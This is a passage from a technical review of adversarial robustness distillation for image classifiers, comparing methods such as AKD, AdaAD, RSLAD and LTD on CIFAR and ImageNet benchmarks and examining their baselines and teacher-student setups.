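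AdaAD is meant to let the target change as the image is perturbed, whereas ARD and RSLAD train the student to give the same output everywhere within the perturbation limit. Huang and colleagues argue that a fixed target makes the student too smooth and reduces clean accuracy. Their best evidence is an experiment on CIFAR-10, with a WideResNet-34-10 teacher and a ResNet-18 student, that raised the training limit from 8/255 to 32/255. AdaAD's clean accuracy barely changed, and its robust accuracy under AutoAttack, still measured at 8/255, rose from 50.06% to 52.86%, above the teacher's 51.79%. For the other methods, clean accuracy fell below 60% and robust accuracy below 40%.

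However, a student that fitted AdaAD's loss perfectly would copy its teacher exactly within the perturbation limit, including its mistakes. That is a sensible goal if the teacher is larger and more robust. If the two are the same size, the student can beat its teacher only by copying it imperfectly. The same is true of Papernot and colleagues' defensive distillation and of AKD without the true label.

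The equal-size results only loosely fit this concern. Under AutoAttack, AdaAD beat RSLAD by 2.7 points when the teacher was a WideResNet-34-20 and the student a ResNet-18. When both were ResNet-18s, the lead shrank to about half a point, which could easily be chance. Accuracy in that setting was 49.61% for AdaAD, 49.06% for RSLAD, 48.84% for AKD, 48.20% for IAD and 46.61% for ARD. Adversarial training without a teacher reached 47.69%, so ARD did worse than using no teacher.

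AdvFunMatch, by Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *AdvFunMatch*, uses nearly the same idea. Its attack maximises KL(*p*(*x̃*) ‖ *q*(*x̃*)) over altered images *x̃*, and the student minimises

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,q(x)\big)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\tilde x)\,\|\,q(\tilde x)\big)$$

with λ = 0.9. Wu and colleagues isolated the effect of the attack by keeping this training loss and changing only how they found *x̃*. The teacher was a WideResNet-28-10, about three times the size of the ResNet-18 student, and the dataset was CIFAR-10.

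| Attack during training (10 steps) | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Raises the student's loss on the true label | 85.42% | 48.99% |
| Moves the student away from the teacher's clean output | 84.99% | 49.58% |
| Maximises disagreement, without the teacher's gradient | 84.36% | 49.96% |
| Maximises disagreement, with the teacher's gradient | 86.67% | 52.53% |

Nearly all of the gain depends on computing gradients through the teacher as well as the student. The teacher's output changes whenever the image changes, so an attack that uses only the student's gradient moves toward points where the teacher's output has changed too. When the teacher is the same size as the student, using both gradients roughly doubles the computation in each attack step. Wu and colleagues save time by taking two large steps instead of ten small ones. Their two-step attack gave 51.47% with the teacher's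 gradient and 44.81% without it.

The student remained far less robust than its teacher, which reached 67.31% accuracy under AutoAttack and had trained on 20 million generated images. These results show that disagreement attacks help a small student recover some of a strong teacher's robustness, but they don't show that the attacks help when the student and teacher are the same size.

### Temperature and the order of the KL term

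| Method | Teacher's input | Student's input | True label in the target | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARD | Clean | Attacked | Only if α < 1, on clean images | 30 on CIFAR-10, 5 on CIFAR-100 |
| RSLAD | Clean | Clean and attacked | No | 1 |
| IAD-I | Clean | Attacked | Not on CIFAR | 1 |
| AKD | Attacked | Attacked | Yes | No temperature in the loss |
| AdaAD | Attacked, if α = 1 | Attacked, if α = 1 | No | Value not stated |
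| AdvFunMatch | Clean and attacked | Clean and attacked | No | 1 |

ARD trains its teacher at the ordinary temperature, so its high distillation temperature does not produce the enormous logits of defensive distillation. The loss divides both networks' logits by 30, so a student that matches the softened output ends up with logits about the same size as the teacher's. The robustness also changes little under stronger attacks. A MobileNetV2 student of a WideResNet-34-10 had 50.42% robust accuracy against 20 steps of PGD and 49.98% against 1,000.

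KL divergence is not symmetric. KL(*p* ‖ *q*) is the average of log(*p*/*q*) weighted by *p*, so with the teacher first, the loss is large when the teacher gives a class high probability and the student gives it little. With the student first, the loss is large when the student gives a class substantial probability and the teacher gives it almost none. The papers on ARD, RSLAD, IAD and AdaAD put the student first, and the AdvFunMatch paper puts the teacher first.

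The order in which a paper prints the terms of the KL divergence may differ from the order its code computes, so the code is worth checking before reproducing these methods. Several of the papers also write cross-entropy with the prediction first and the label second, although the formula only works with the label as the reference. PyTorch's KL function takes the prediction as its first argument but computes the divergence with the target first.

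When the two outputs are close, the order makes little difference. If the teacher outputs (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the student outputs (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the logit gradients are (−0.10, 0, 0.10) with the teacher first and about (−0.11, −0.01, 0.13) with the student first.

### Training without adversarial examples

Attacking every training image is slow. When Goldblum and colleagues distilled a WideResNet-34-10 into a MobileNetV2, ARD took 41 hours on one graphics card, while distillation on clean images took five. Their ResNet-18 student trained only on clean images kept most of the robustness of its equal-size teacher, but other teacher-student pairs did much worse. These are their results for MobileNetV2 students of WideResNet-34-10 teachers, with robust accuracy measured under 20-step PGD.

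| Dataset and teacher's training | Teacher's robust accuracy | Student's robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 45.75% | 5.46% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 56.61% | 21.69% |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial training | 28.36% | 1.30% |

The size gap cannot be the whole explanation, because the same MobileNetV2 reached 38.21% with a ResNet-18 teacher that was less robust than either CIFAR-10 teacher in the table. Goldblum and colleagues ran only one equal-size experiment with a robust teacher on clean images, so it is unclear whether a WideResNet student would have copied a WideResNet teacher better.

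The transfer is also extremely sensitive to the weight given to the true label. With the ResNet-18 teacher and the MobileNetV2 student, a weight of just 1% cut robust accuracy from 38.21% to 28.36%. A weight of 5% cut it to 9.65%, while clean accuracy rose from 76.86% to 91.58%. AKD's target can contain 20% of the true label without this collapse, probably because AKD applies the label to attacked images, where relying on brittle features leads to wrong predictions. On clean images those features predict the label well, so even a small reward for the correct label makes the student more likely to use them.

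Temperature mattered less. The same student had 35.44% robust accuracy at a temperature of 1 and between 38.2% and 38.7% at temperatures from 10 to 100. Ordinary image augmentation helped more, as robust accuracy was 32.05% without random crops and flips. Goldblum and colleagues suggest that augmentation exposes the student to the teacher's behaviour at more points. Adding images from attacks on the teacher barely raised robust accuracy, to 38.33%.

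Awais, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *MixACM*, took this idea further. Their student trains on mixup images, each a weighted blend of two training images with the labels blended in the same proportion, and learns to match the teacher's internal features as well as its output. A convolutional network processes an image through many channels, each of which responds to a particular pattern. At the end of each block of layers, MixACM records the largest value in every channel, which gives a list of numbers $a_i$ for block *i*. It scales each list to length 1 and penalises the difference between the two networks:

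$$\sum_i\left\|\frac{a_i^{\text{teacher}}}{\|a_i^{\text{teacher}}\|_2}-\frac{a_i^{\text{student}}}{\|a_i^{\text{student}}\|_2}\right\|_2^2$$

The loss also includes a KL term on the outputs and the usual mixup loss on the labels. The rationale for matching channels is that adversarial examples activate channels that natural images rarely activate, and adversarial training suppresses these activations. A student that copies which channels respond strongly might therefore become robust without training on adversarial examples. Networks with the same architecture have the same number of channels, so their lists of channel activations can be compared directly. Otherwise, MixACM has to convert one list to the length of the other. Another approach matches the two networks' input gradients, which requires extra computation that MixACM avoids.

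Awais and colleagues support MixACM with two theorems. The first bounds the student's robust error using its adversarial loss and its worst-case distance from the teacher, both of which normally require an attack to compute. The second shows that mixup losses, which need no attack, bound the student's adversarial losses on the true labels and on the teacher's labels. It assumes that the teacher has the same structure as the student, applies only to fully connected networks that separate two classes, and needs further assumptions. It does not cover the convolutional networks or the channel matching that MixACM uses. The main evidence for the method therefore comes from experiments on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, where Awais and colleagues report robustness comparable to the best methods of the time and higher clean accuracy.

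## Robust teachers of the same size on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

Maroto and colleagues introduced AKD in 2022, a method that mixes the true label with the teacher's output on attacked images. They gave teacher and student the same architecture in nearly every experiment. On CIFAR-10, a WideResNet-28 student trained with AKD was three points more robust than its teacher and slightly more accurate on clean images. The other gains are smaller or may come from a weak baseline.

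### The main results

In most of the experiments, the teacher and student are both ResNet-18s. Maroto and colleagues trained each teacher for up to 50 epochs, cutting the learning rate by 10% after every epoch. They trained the student for 50 epochs with a learning rate that rose once and then fell. They always trained the student on seven-step PGD attacks with a perturbation limit of 8/255, and measured its robust accuracy with AutoAttack at the same limit.

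For the larger experiments, Maroto and colleagues used a WideResNet-28 with about 36 million parameters. They trained both the teacher and the student with the full recipe from *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021), which they describe as the state of the art. The recipe combines adversarial training with stronger image augmentation, extra images from a generative model trained only on the original training set, and weight averaging. Weight averaging keeps a running average of the network's weights during training and uses the averaged network for testing.

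In this table, each cell gives clean accuracy and then accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Dataset | Network | No teacher | Student of a robust same-size teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 84.22% / 46.99% | 82.70% / 47.66% |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28 | 87.78% / 58.18% | 88.40% / 61.23% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 56.91% / 19.67% | 56.87% / 24.61% |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-28 | 61.98% / 29.58% | 62.18% / 30.67% |

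Three of the four students gained robustness with little or no loss of clean accuracy. The fourth, the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, gained 0.7 points of robustness but lost 1.5 points of clean accuracy, a result that TRADES might match without a teacher.

The gains follow no clear pattern. Maroto and colleagues say the effect is more noticeable on bigger models. This is true on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 the smaller network gained almost five points and the larger only about one. They also found AKD more effective on CIFAR-100 and suggest this is because many of its classes resemble each other, so the teacher's probabilities carry more information. That fits the ResNet-18 results, but the WideResNet-28 gained three times as much on CIFAR-10 as on CIFAR-100.

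For the WideResNet-28, the network in the "no teacher" column is also the teacher, so those students did beat their teachers. Maroto and colleagues stopped the ResNet-18 teachers after 20 or 30 epochs, and their tables don't include the accuracy of the stopped teachers. The tables therefore allow a comparison between the ResNet-18 students and a fully trained network, but not between the students and their actual teachers.

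### When to stop training the teacher

To find when to stop training the teacher, Maroto and colleagues adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, saved it at different epochs, and distilled each version into a new student without mixing in the true label. The student's robust accuracy was highest when the teacher's training had stopped partway, but its clean accuracy was lower than with a fully trained teacher.

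They think several effects contribute. Late in adversarial training, a network memorises its training images more than it learns from them, and its robust test accuracy may already be falling. It is also more confident, so its outputs reveal less about the other classes. These effects are closely related, because a network that has memorised an image gives nearly all the probability to the correct class, and a student that copies this output learns little more than it would from the one-hot label.

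Early stopping did not help the WideResNet-28. These are the CIFAR-10 results without label mixing.

| Network | Clean | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, fully trained | 87.78% | 61.60% | 58.18% |
| Student of that teacher | 88.09% | 62.58% | 60.55% |
| Student of a teacher stopped at epoch 100 | 87.41% | 61.47% | 59.97% |

Stopping at epoch 100 lowered the student's scores by more than half a point on every measure. Maroto and colleagues believe the stronger augmentation delays memorisation, so early stopping has less to prevent. Rebuffi and colleagues' training curves support this. When they added images generated by a diffusion model, robust test accuracy no longer fell after the learning rate dropped.

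But memorisation by the teacher can't be the whole explanation. When Maroto and colleagues distilled a WideResNet-28 trained with the same recipe into a ResNet-18, the student was most robust if the teacher's training was stopped early. The two experiments used the same kind of teacher and differed only in the student. A small student may find a less developed teacher easier to copy, which is how earlier research explained the benefit of early stopping in ordinary distillation. However, this would not explain why early stopping also helped when both networks were ResNet-18s, so there are probably two separate effects.

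### How much weight to give the true label

With a robust ResNet-18 teacher on CIFAR-10, the student's robust accuracy was highest when the teacher's output made up most of the target. The main result used a teacher weight of 0.75 and a teacher whose training stopped at epoch 30, which gave 82.70% clean accuracy and 47.66% robust accuracy. A weight of 0.5 and a teacher stopped at epoch 20 gave 83.13% clean accuracy and 47.33% robust accuracy, so the student was not very sensitive to these choices.

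A teacher trained only on clean images needs much more correction from the true label. Raising the teacher's weight in the target from 0.5 to 0.6 cut the student's robust accuracy from 44.63% to 39.80% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged, at about 86.2%. AKD trains the student to match the teacher's output on attacked images, where a conventionally trained teacher is usually wrong. When the teacher is wrong, only the true label favors the correct class.

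The WideResNet-28, which had a robust teacher, gained only a little from mixing in the label. On CIFAR-10, lowering the teacher's weight from 1 to 0.8 raised clean accuracy from 88.09% to 88.40% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 60.55% to 61.23%. About 2.4 points of the three-point gain over the teacher were therefore present without label mixing. On CIFAR-100, the same change raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.09 points and lowered accuracy under 20-step PGD by 0.24 points, so it made no real difference.

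### Teachers trained on weaker and stronger attacks

The main tables in the AKD paper use the stopping epoch and teacher weight that worked best for each teacher, which makes the teachers hard to compare. The supplement also has results with both fixed, at epoch 20 and a weight of 0.5. In those results, the ResNet-18 teachers differ only in the perturbation limit of the attacks they trained on, and the students all trained at 8/255. Each cell shows clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack.

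| Teacher's training limit | CIFAR-10 student | CIFAR-100 student |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean images) | 86.28% / 44.63% | 61.90% / 21.23% |
| 2/255 | 86.25% / 46.13% | 61.64% / 22.33% |
| 8/255 | 83.13% / 47.33% | 57.74% / 23.59% |
| 16/255 | 82.15% / 47.25% | – |
| No teacher | 84.22% / 46.99% | 56.91% / 19.67% |

On CIFAR-10, the student of a clean-trained teacher gained 2.1 points of clean accuracy but lost 2.4 points of robust accuracy. This result doesn't support Maroto and colleagues' conclusion that clean-trained teachers raise the student's clean accuracy while preserving its robustness.

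On CIFAR-10, the teacher trained at 2/255 gave the student the same clean accuracy as the clean-trained teacher did, and 1.5 points more robustness. A network trained on very small attacks apparently keeps the features that help on ordinary images but loses the most fragile ones. The student was still 0.9 points less robust than the network without a teacher, but its clean accuracy was two points higher. It is unknown whether this trade-off is better than the one TRADES offers, because Maroto and colleagues did not tune a network without a teacher to the same clean accuracy.

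Training the teacher at 16/255 improved neither the student's clean accuracy nor its robust accuracy. With a teacher stopped at epoch 30 and given a weight of 0.75, the student's clean accuracy was 76.76%, about six points lower than with an 8/255 teacher at the same settings, and its robust accuracy was also slightly lower. Maroto and colleagues suggest that changes this large may start to be visible to people.

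They also tried a teacher that needs less compute because it trains on attacks made in a single gradient step at 8/255. Its student had 83.80% clean and 47.05% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and 58.38% and 23.44% on CIFAR-100. Compared with using the seven-step teacher in the table, this lowered robust accuracy by less than 0.3 points and raised clean accuracy by more than half a point. The teacher can therefore train on quite weak attacks if the student trains on strong ones.

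The single-step teacher is less dependable, however. On CIFAR-100, stopping its training at epoch 30 and raising its weight to 0.75 reduced the student's robust accuracy from 23.44% to 20.93%, but the same change improved the student of the seven-step teacher. Single-step adversarial training is prone to catastrophic overfitting, a sudden loss of robustness to stronger attacks. This may have happened to the single-step teacher between epochs 20 and 30, though the paper does not report its accuracy at either epoch.

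### Four teachers instead of one

An ensemble averages the outputs of several networks. Maroto and colleagues trained four ResNet-18 teachers that differed only in their random starting weights and used the average of their probabilities in the target:

$$\frac{\alpha}{4}\sum_{m=1}^{4}p_m(x')+(1-\alpha)\,y$$

where $p_m(x')$ is the output of teacher *m* on the attacked image and α is the total weight of the teachers. Each individual teacher is the same size as the student, although the four together have four times as many parameters.

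| Teachers' training, stopping epoch, α | CIFAR-10: one teacher | CIFAR-10: four teachers | CIFAR-100: one teacher | CIFAR-100: four teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images, 20, 0.5 | 86.28% / 44.63% | 86.91% / 45.64% | 61.90% / 21.23% | 63.11% / 21.98% |
| Seven-step PGD, 20, 0.5 | 83.13% / 47.33% | 83.48% / 47.61% | 57.74% / 23.59% | 58.02% / 24.27% |
| Seven-step PGD, 30, 0.75 | 82.70% / 47.66% | 82.96% / 47.96% | 56.87% / 24.61% | 58.34% / 24.93% |

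Four teachers improved both clean and robust accuracy in every row, usually by less than a point. Four single-step teachers perhaps offer the best balance of accuracy and computation. Maroto and colleagues estimate that training them takes about as much computation as training one seven-step teacher. On CIFAR-100, their student had 58.79% clean and 24.64% robust accuracy, matching the robust accuracy of the best student with one seven-step teacher and exceeding its clean accuracy by almost two points.

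The ensemble itself was not more robust than a single adversarially trained ResNet-18. Under seven-step PGD, the ensemble had 52.74% robust accuracy and the single network had 53.56%. Under AutoAttack, the ensemble scored higher, with 51.58% compared to 46.99%. Maroto and colleagues distrust the ensemble's AutoAttack figure because the gradient-free part of the attack did not work properly on it, and they recommend testing the ensemble with attacks designed for ensembles.

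An averaged teacher may improve its student without being more robust itself because its soft labels better reflect uncertainty. If one teacher gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on an attacked image and another gives it 0.3, their average of 0.6 indicates that the image is difficult. Either teacher alone would have given a confident answer that depended on its random starting weights. Maroto and colleagues did not test this explanation.

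The ensemble also had lower clean accuracy than the single network (81.86% compared with 84.22%), although averaging independently trained networks usually raises clean accuracy. The single network may have followed a different training schedule from the ensemble's members. The paper's description of the set-up gives one schedule for teachers and another for students, but does not mention the network without a teacher.

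An ensemble can include teachers trained in different ways. Maroto and colleagues combined two clean-trained teachers with two adversarially trained ones and gradually shifted weight from one pair to the other. The student's clean and robust accuracy changed smoothly, so adjusting the weights can control the balance between them.

They repeated several of these experiments with RSLAD, which they extended to mix the true label into the target. With an adversarially trained ResNet-18 teacher, early stopping and label mixing, the RSLAD student had 82.60% clean and 47.31% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, close to AKD's 82.70% and 47.66%. With a clean-trained teacher, RSLAD lost less robustness than AKD. Its student had 46.11% robust accuracy even without label mixing, probably because RSLAD uses the teacher's output on the clean image, where a clean-trained teacher is usually right.

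### Confidence and difficult images

Maroto and colleagues also tracked the average entropy of a ResNet-18's output on the CIFAR-10 training images to see how distillation changes the student's confidence. Entropy is zero when a network gives one class all the probability and highest when it gives every class the same probability. AKD students had higher entropy than their teachers, so they were less confident.

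For a closer look they trained networks on only two CIFAR-10 classes, cars and planes, and scored the difficulty of each image by the network's average loss on it during training:

$$S(x)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}H\big(y,\,f_k(x)\big)$$

Here $f_k$ is the network after epoch *k*, *K* is the number of epochs and *H* is cross-entropy. The score is low for images that the network classifies correctly from the start and high for those it learns late or never. The easiest plane images had plain blue skies. Planes against cluttered backgrounds and cars against sky-like ones were among the hardest, which suggests that the network relied heavily on colour and background.

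Maroto and colleagues then recorded the probability that the teacher and the student gave the correct class after every epoch. The two networks' probabilities changed in nearly the same way on easy images but diverged on difficult ones, especially when the images were attacked. By the end of training, the student gave the correct class a higher probability than the teacher did on difficult images and a slightly lower one on the easiest. The same happened on clean images, but the improvement was smaller.

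They describe the effect as better calibration. A network is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that it correctly classifies 70% of the images for which its confidence is 0.7. They did not measure calibration. Higher entropy shows that a network is less confident, which improves calibration only if the network was overconfident before. Adversarially trained networks are often less overconfident than conventional ones. Wu, Wang and Chen (2023) found this in *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* when they compared the outputs of robust and ordinary ResNet-18s.

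The two-class experiment also can't test whether the student learns which classes resemble each other, because with two classes a target of 0.7 and 0.3 shows only how difficult the image is. Soft labels still helped on difficult images, so at least part of the benefit does not depend on similarities between wrong classes.

The two-class results may not apply to the full dataset. In the two-class experiment, an early-stopped teacher raised the correct class's probability only for the most difficult images and lowered it for most others, although early stopping had improved robust accuracy with ten classes. The best teacher weight was 0.3, compared with 0.75 for the main CIFAR-10 result.

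### A stronger baseline for ResNet-18

The nearly five-point gain for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 depends on a baseline of 19.67%, which is low for this network. Wu, Wang and Chen trained a ResNet-18 without a teacher as a baseline for their method, and reported results for both the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy and the last one. The table compares their results with those of the AKD study, again with clean accuracy first and accuracy under AutoAttack second.

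| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| AKD study, no teacher | 84.22% / 46.99% | 56.91% / 19.67% |
| AKD study, student of a robust teacher | 82.70% / 47.66% | 56.87% / 24.61% |
| Adversarial training, last checkpoint | 83.77% / 43.19% | 56.58% / 19.66% |
| Adversarial training, best checkpoint | 82.52% / 48.81% | 55.81% / 24.95% |
| TRADES, last checkpoint | 82.42% / 48.17% | 56.01% / 23.78% |
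| TRADES, best checkpoint | 82.95% / 50.10% | 56.37% / 24.71% |

On CIFAR-100, the last checkpoint of plain adversarial training had almost exactly the same robust accuracy as the AKD study's network trained without a teacher, and the best checkpoint was slightly more robust than the AKD student. Using the best checkpoint instead of the last raised robust accuracy by 5.3 points without a teacher, while distillation raised it by 4.9 points. Robust overfitting in the baseline might therefore account for most or all of the AKD gain. TRADES came within a point of the AKD student even at its last checkpoint.

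This is not proof, because the two groups used different training recipes and the nearly identical 19.66% and 19.67% could be a coincidence. Maroto and colleagues also do not say which checkpoint their baseline came from. On CIFAR-10 it falls between Wu, Wang and Chen's best and last checkpoints, so it was not overfitted to the same degree. Those best checkpoints also have a slight advantage if they were chosen using the same images that were used to report the result. Compared with the best checkpoint of plain adversarial training on CIFAR-100, the AKD student has about one point more clean accuracy and roughly the same robustness, rather than a large gain in robustness with no loss of clean accuracy.

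If the baseline was overfitted, that would also weaken the explanation based on similar classes. Rice and colleagues measured a proportionally larger drop from overfitting on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, so a method that only prevents overfitting would look especially good on CIFAR-100, even if the teacher's outputs contained no useful information about which classes are similar.

On CIFAR-10 the comparison is worse for AKD. The best checkpoint of plain adversarial training has 1.2 points more robust accuracy than the student and nearly the same clean accuracy, and the best TRADES checkpoint beats the student on both. Weight averaging alone does better still. In *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021), a ResNet-18 trained with averaged weights and no teacher has 83.12% clean and 50.52% robust accuracy. Adding CutMix, which pastes part of one image onto another, changes these to 80.57%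 and 52.28%. The teachers in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) include two public networks of about the same size, which reach 55.54% and 58.50% robust accuracy with the help of generated images.

In these comparisons, the AKD student falls well short of the best ResNet-18 trained without a teacher. AKD may still have an effect, because a better recipe could improve the student as well. Isolating the teacher's effect would require training both networks with the same code and schedule and stopping each at its own best checkpoint. The AKD study does not report this comparison for ResNet-18.

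### The WideResNet baseline

Robust overfitting is less likely to explain the WideResNet-28 results, because the generated images largely prevent it. But the baseline, Maroto and colleagues' network without a teacher, is less robust than the one Rebuffi and colleagues trained with the original recipe.

| WideResNet-28 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| AKD study, no teacher | 87.78% / 58.18% | 61.98% / 29.58% |
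| AKD study, student | 88.40% / 61.23% | 62.18% / 30.67% |
| Original, generated images | 85.97% / 60.73% | 59.18% / 30.81% |
| Original, generated images and CutMix | 87.33% / 60.73% | 62.41% / 32.06% |

When trained with generated images and CutMix, the original network is about 2.5 points more robust than the AKD study's baseline on both datasets. The CIFAR-10 student gained only 0.5 points of robust accuracy over the original, instead of 3.05, but also a point of clean accuracy. The CIFAR-100 student was worse than the original on both measures, losing 1.4 points of robust accuracy.

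Rebuffi and colleagues' figures seem reliable. They ran AutoAttack together with another attack, found that AutoAttack alone gave almost the same result, and checked for signs of gradient masking. RobustBench provides a further check on the recipe, though for a larger network, a WideResNet-70-16 trained with generated images and CutMix. Lee and Chung list its RobustBench accuracies as 88.54% clean and 64.20% under AutoAttack, the same as in the original paper.

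Maroto and colleagues don't explain why their baseline is lower. They say they used the recipe's default settings, but they mention Cutout, which blanks out part of an image, rather than CutMix. They also say the teacher was trained with adversarial training. Rebuffi and colleagues used TRADES with ten attack steps and, when they added generated images, trained for the equivalent of 800 passes through CIFAR-10 with batches of 1,024 images. Any of these differences could contribute to the lower baseline.

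The comparison within the AKD study is still informative because the teacher and student share an architecture, data and most of the training recipe. With that recipe, the CIFAR-10 student beat its teacher by three points. It is unclear whether distillation would improve the stronger original network by a similar amount, or whether it mainly makes up for something missing from the teacher's training. Distilling the original CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks into students of the same size would settle this.

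Neither version is close to the best results today. Lee and Chung's list includes a WideResNet-28-10 from 2023 with 92.16% clean and 67.73% robust accuracy, so the 61.23% in the AKD study is now weak evidence of what the architecture can achieve.

### Repeated runs and the choice of settings

Maroto and colleagues report averages of four runs only for ResNet-18 students on CIFAR-10. Their main student in that setting reached 47.66% robust accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.17 points. They report no spread for the 46.99% baseline, but if it varies by a similar amount, the 0.67-point gain is unlikely to be due to chance. Differences between research groups are a bigger concern because they are large compared with this gain. Plain adversarial training of the same network gave robust accuracies from 46.70% in Zhu and colleagues' experiments to 48.81% at Wu, Wang and Chen's best checkpoint.

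The paper does not report the spread of results for CIFAR-100 or for the WideResNet-28. Rebuffi and colleagues trained ten WideResNet-28-10 networks on CIFAR-10 with CutMix and without generated images. Their robust accuracy varied by 0.24 points around an average of 57.50%. If the variation in the AKD study was similar, its three-point gain on CIFAR-10 is far too large to be due to chance. The half-point advantage over the original recipe could easily be due to chance.

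The choice of settings adds a smaller bias. For each ResNet-18 teacher in the main tables, Maroto and colleagues picked the stopping epoch and label weight that gave the highest robust accuracy, or the highest clean accuracy if the teacher had trained on clean images. They don't describe a separate validation set, so they may well have chosen these settings on the test images. Rebuffi and colleagues set aside 1,024 images for choosing settings and checkpoints.

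With the more cautious settings in the supplement, the student of a robust teacher had 47.33% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, which halves the gain over the baseline from 0.67 points to 0.34. On CIFAR-100 it had 23.59% instead of 24.61%, still almost four points above the baseline. Choosing settings on test data could therefore explain a good part of the ResNet-18 gain on CIFAR-10 but only a small part of the gain on CIFAR-100, where the main concern is that the baseline overfitted.

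### Later tests

Huang and colleagues' equal-size comparison from 2023 is the closest thing to a replication of AKD. In it, AKD beat adversarial training without a teacher by 1.15 points under AutoAttack, a somewhat larger gain than in the original study. Huang's group had a competing method and so no incentive to exaggerate AKD's gain. Zhu and colleagues' equal-size students beat their teacher by similar margins. A robust same-size teacher thus seems to improve a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 by one or two points over an ordinary baseline, although those students are no more robust than the best checkpoint of Wu, Wang and Chen's network.

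Lee and Chung (2026) tested the advice to stop the teacher early. They trained one ResNet-18 adversarially for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 and kept both the checkpoint with the highest robust test accuracy, usually between epochs 100 and 120, and the final network. They used each as the teacher of a new ResNet-18, with ARD as the loss. Because both teachers came from the same training run, they differed only in the amount of training.

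The student taught by the teacher's best checkpoint showed less robust overfitting than a network trained without a teacher, and the student taught by the final checkpoint showed more. This agrees with Maroto and colleagues' ResNet-18 results, despite a different loss and training schedule. A same-size teacher that has already overfitted can therefore make the student worse than having no teacher would. Lee and Chung did not repeat the test with a WideResNet-28 trained on generated images, the one equal-size setting where stopping the teacher early had reduced the student's robustness.

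## Teachers trained only on clean images

A conventionally trained teacher has almost no robustness to pass on, but it can still help train a robust student if the student copies its output on clean images. The teacher classifies those images more accurately than a robust network would, and its probabilities reflect which classes resemble each other. The student gets its robustness from training on attacked images, which defensive distillation left out.

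AKD gives the teacher the attacked image, and its CIFAR-10 student lost robustness when the teacher had been trained only on clean images. Most of the methods below instead use the teacher's output on the clean image.

### Low Temperature Distillation

Low Temperature Distillation (LTD), the method of Chen and Lee, starts from a complaint about one-hot labels. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects but have only one label, and the dataset has separate classes for "sunglass" and "sunglasses". LTD replaces these labels in four steps:

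1. Train a teacher on clean images and their true labels at temperature 1.
2. Divide the teacher's logits by a temperature τ and compute its probabilities for each clean training image.
3. Train a student on these probabilities at temperature 1, and attack it with PGD throughout training.
4. Deploy the student at temperature 1.

With TRADES as the base method, the student minimises

$$H\big(p^{(\tau)}(x),\,q(x)\big)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(x)\,\|\,q(x')\big)$$

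The first term trains the student to match the softened teacher on the clean image. The second keeps the student's output on the attacked image close to its output on the clean one. TRADES has the same two terms but uses the true label instead of the teacher's output. LTD uses the true label only to construct the attack. The usual value of λ is 6.

Chen and Lee use a two-class example to argue for a low temperature. Suppose the teacher outputs (0.999, 0.001) at temperature 1 and (0.99, 0.01) at a slightly higher temperature. The softer label is closer to the truth if the second class's true probability is at least 0.4%, which is likely for an ambiguous image. But softening (0.80, 0.20) to (0.75, 0.25) helps only if that probability is at least about 22%.

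They choose the temperature τ in two stages. First they train trial networks on clean images alone, with soft labels at various temperatures, and rule out temperatures that reduce clean accuracy too much. Then they search the remaining range for the temperature that minimizes the loss above. These are their CIFAR-10 results for a WideResNet-34-10.

| Teacher's temperature | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
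|---|---|---|
| No teacher (TRADES) | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 1 | 84.51% | 54.38% |
| 3 | 85.48% | 55.03% |
| 5 | 86.20% | 55.09% |
| 10 | 84.72% | 53.56% |
| 12 | 77.45% | 43.85% |
| 15 | 94.72% | 0.00% |
| 20 | 94.39% | 0.00% |

Softening accounts for only about a third of the two-point gain. At temperature 1, the teacher's output is close to one-hot, but the student was still 1.3 points more robust than the TRADES network. Some of that difference probably comes from the training recipe, because the TRADES figure is a published result from RobustBench. Chen and Lee's comparison includes a WideResNet-34-10 that reached 53.94% without a teacher. That network comes from *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, a study of training settings.

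### How much LTD gains at equal size

Chen and Lee state that the teacher and student have the same architecture, WideResNet-34-10 for CIFAR and ResNet-50 for ImageNet. They don't separately describe the teachers for the two larger networks that produced their highest scores, WideResNet-34-20 on CIFAR-10 and WideResNet-50-2 on ImageNet.

Most of their best results also use adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which perturbs the network's weights as well as its input during training. Each cell in this table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 on CIFAR and 4/255 on ImageNet.

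| Dataset and network | Published network without LTD | With LTD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10, TRADES | 84.92% / 53.08% | 85.63% / 55.09% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10, AWP | 85.36% / 56.17% | 85.21% / 56.90% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-20, AWP | – | 86.28% / 58.19% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-34-10, AWP | 60.38% / 28.86% | 64.32% / 31.13% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 64.02% / 34.96% | 62.40% / 36.82% |
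| ImageNet, WideResNet-50-2 | 68.46% / 38.14% | 68.10% / 42.08% |

The 58.19% on CIFAR-10 comes mostly from network size. The WideResNet-34-20 is twice as wide as the WideResNet-34-10, so it has about four times as many parameters. At equal size, LTD added only 0.7 points to AWP.

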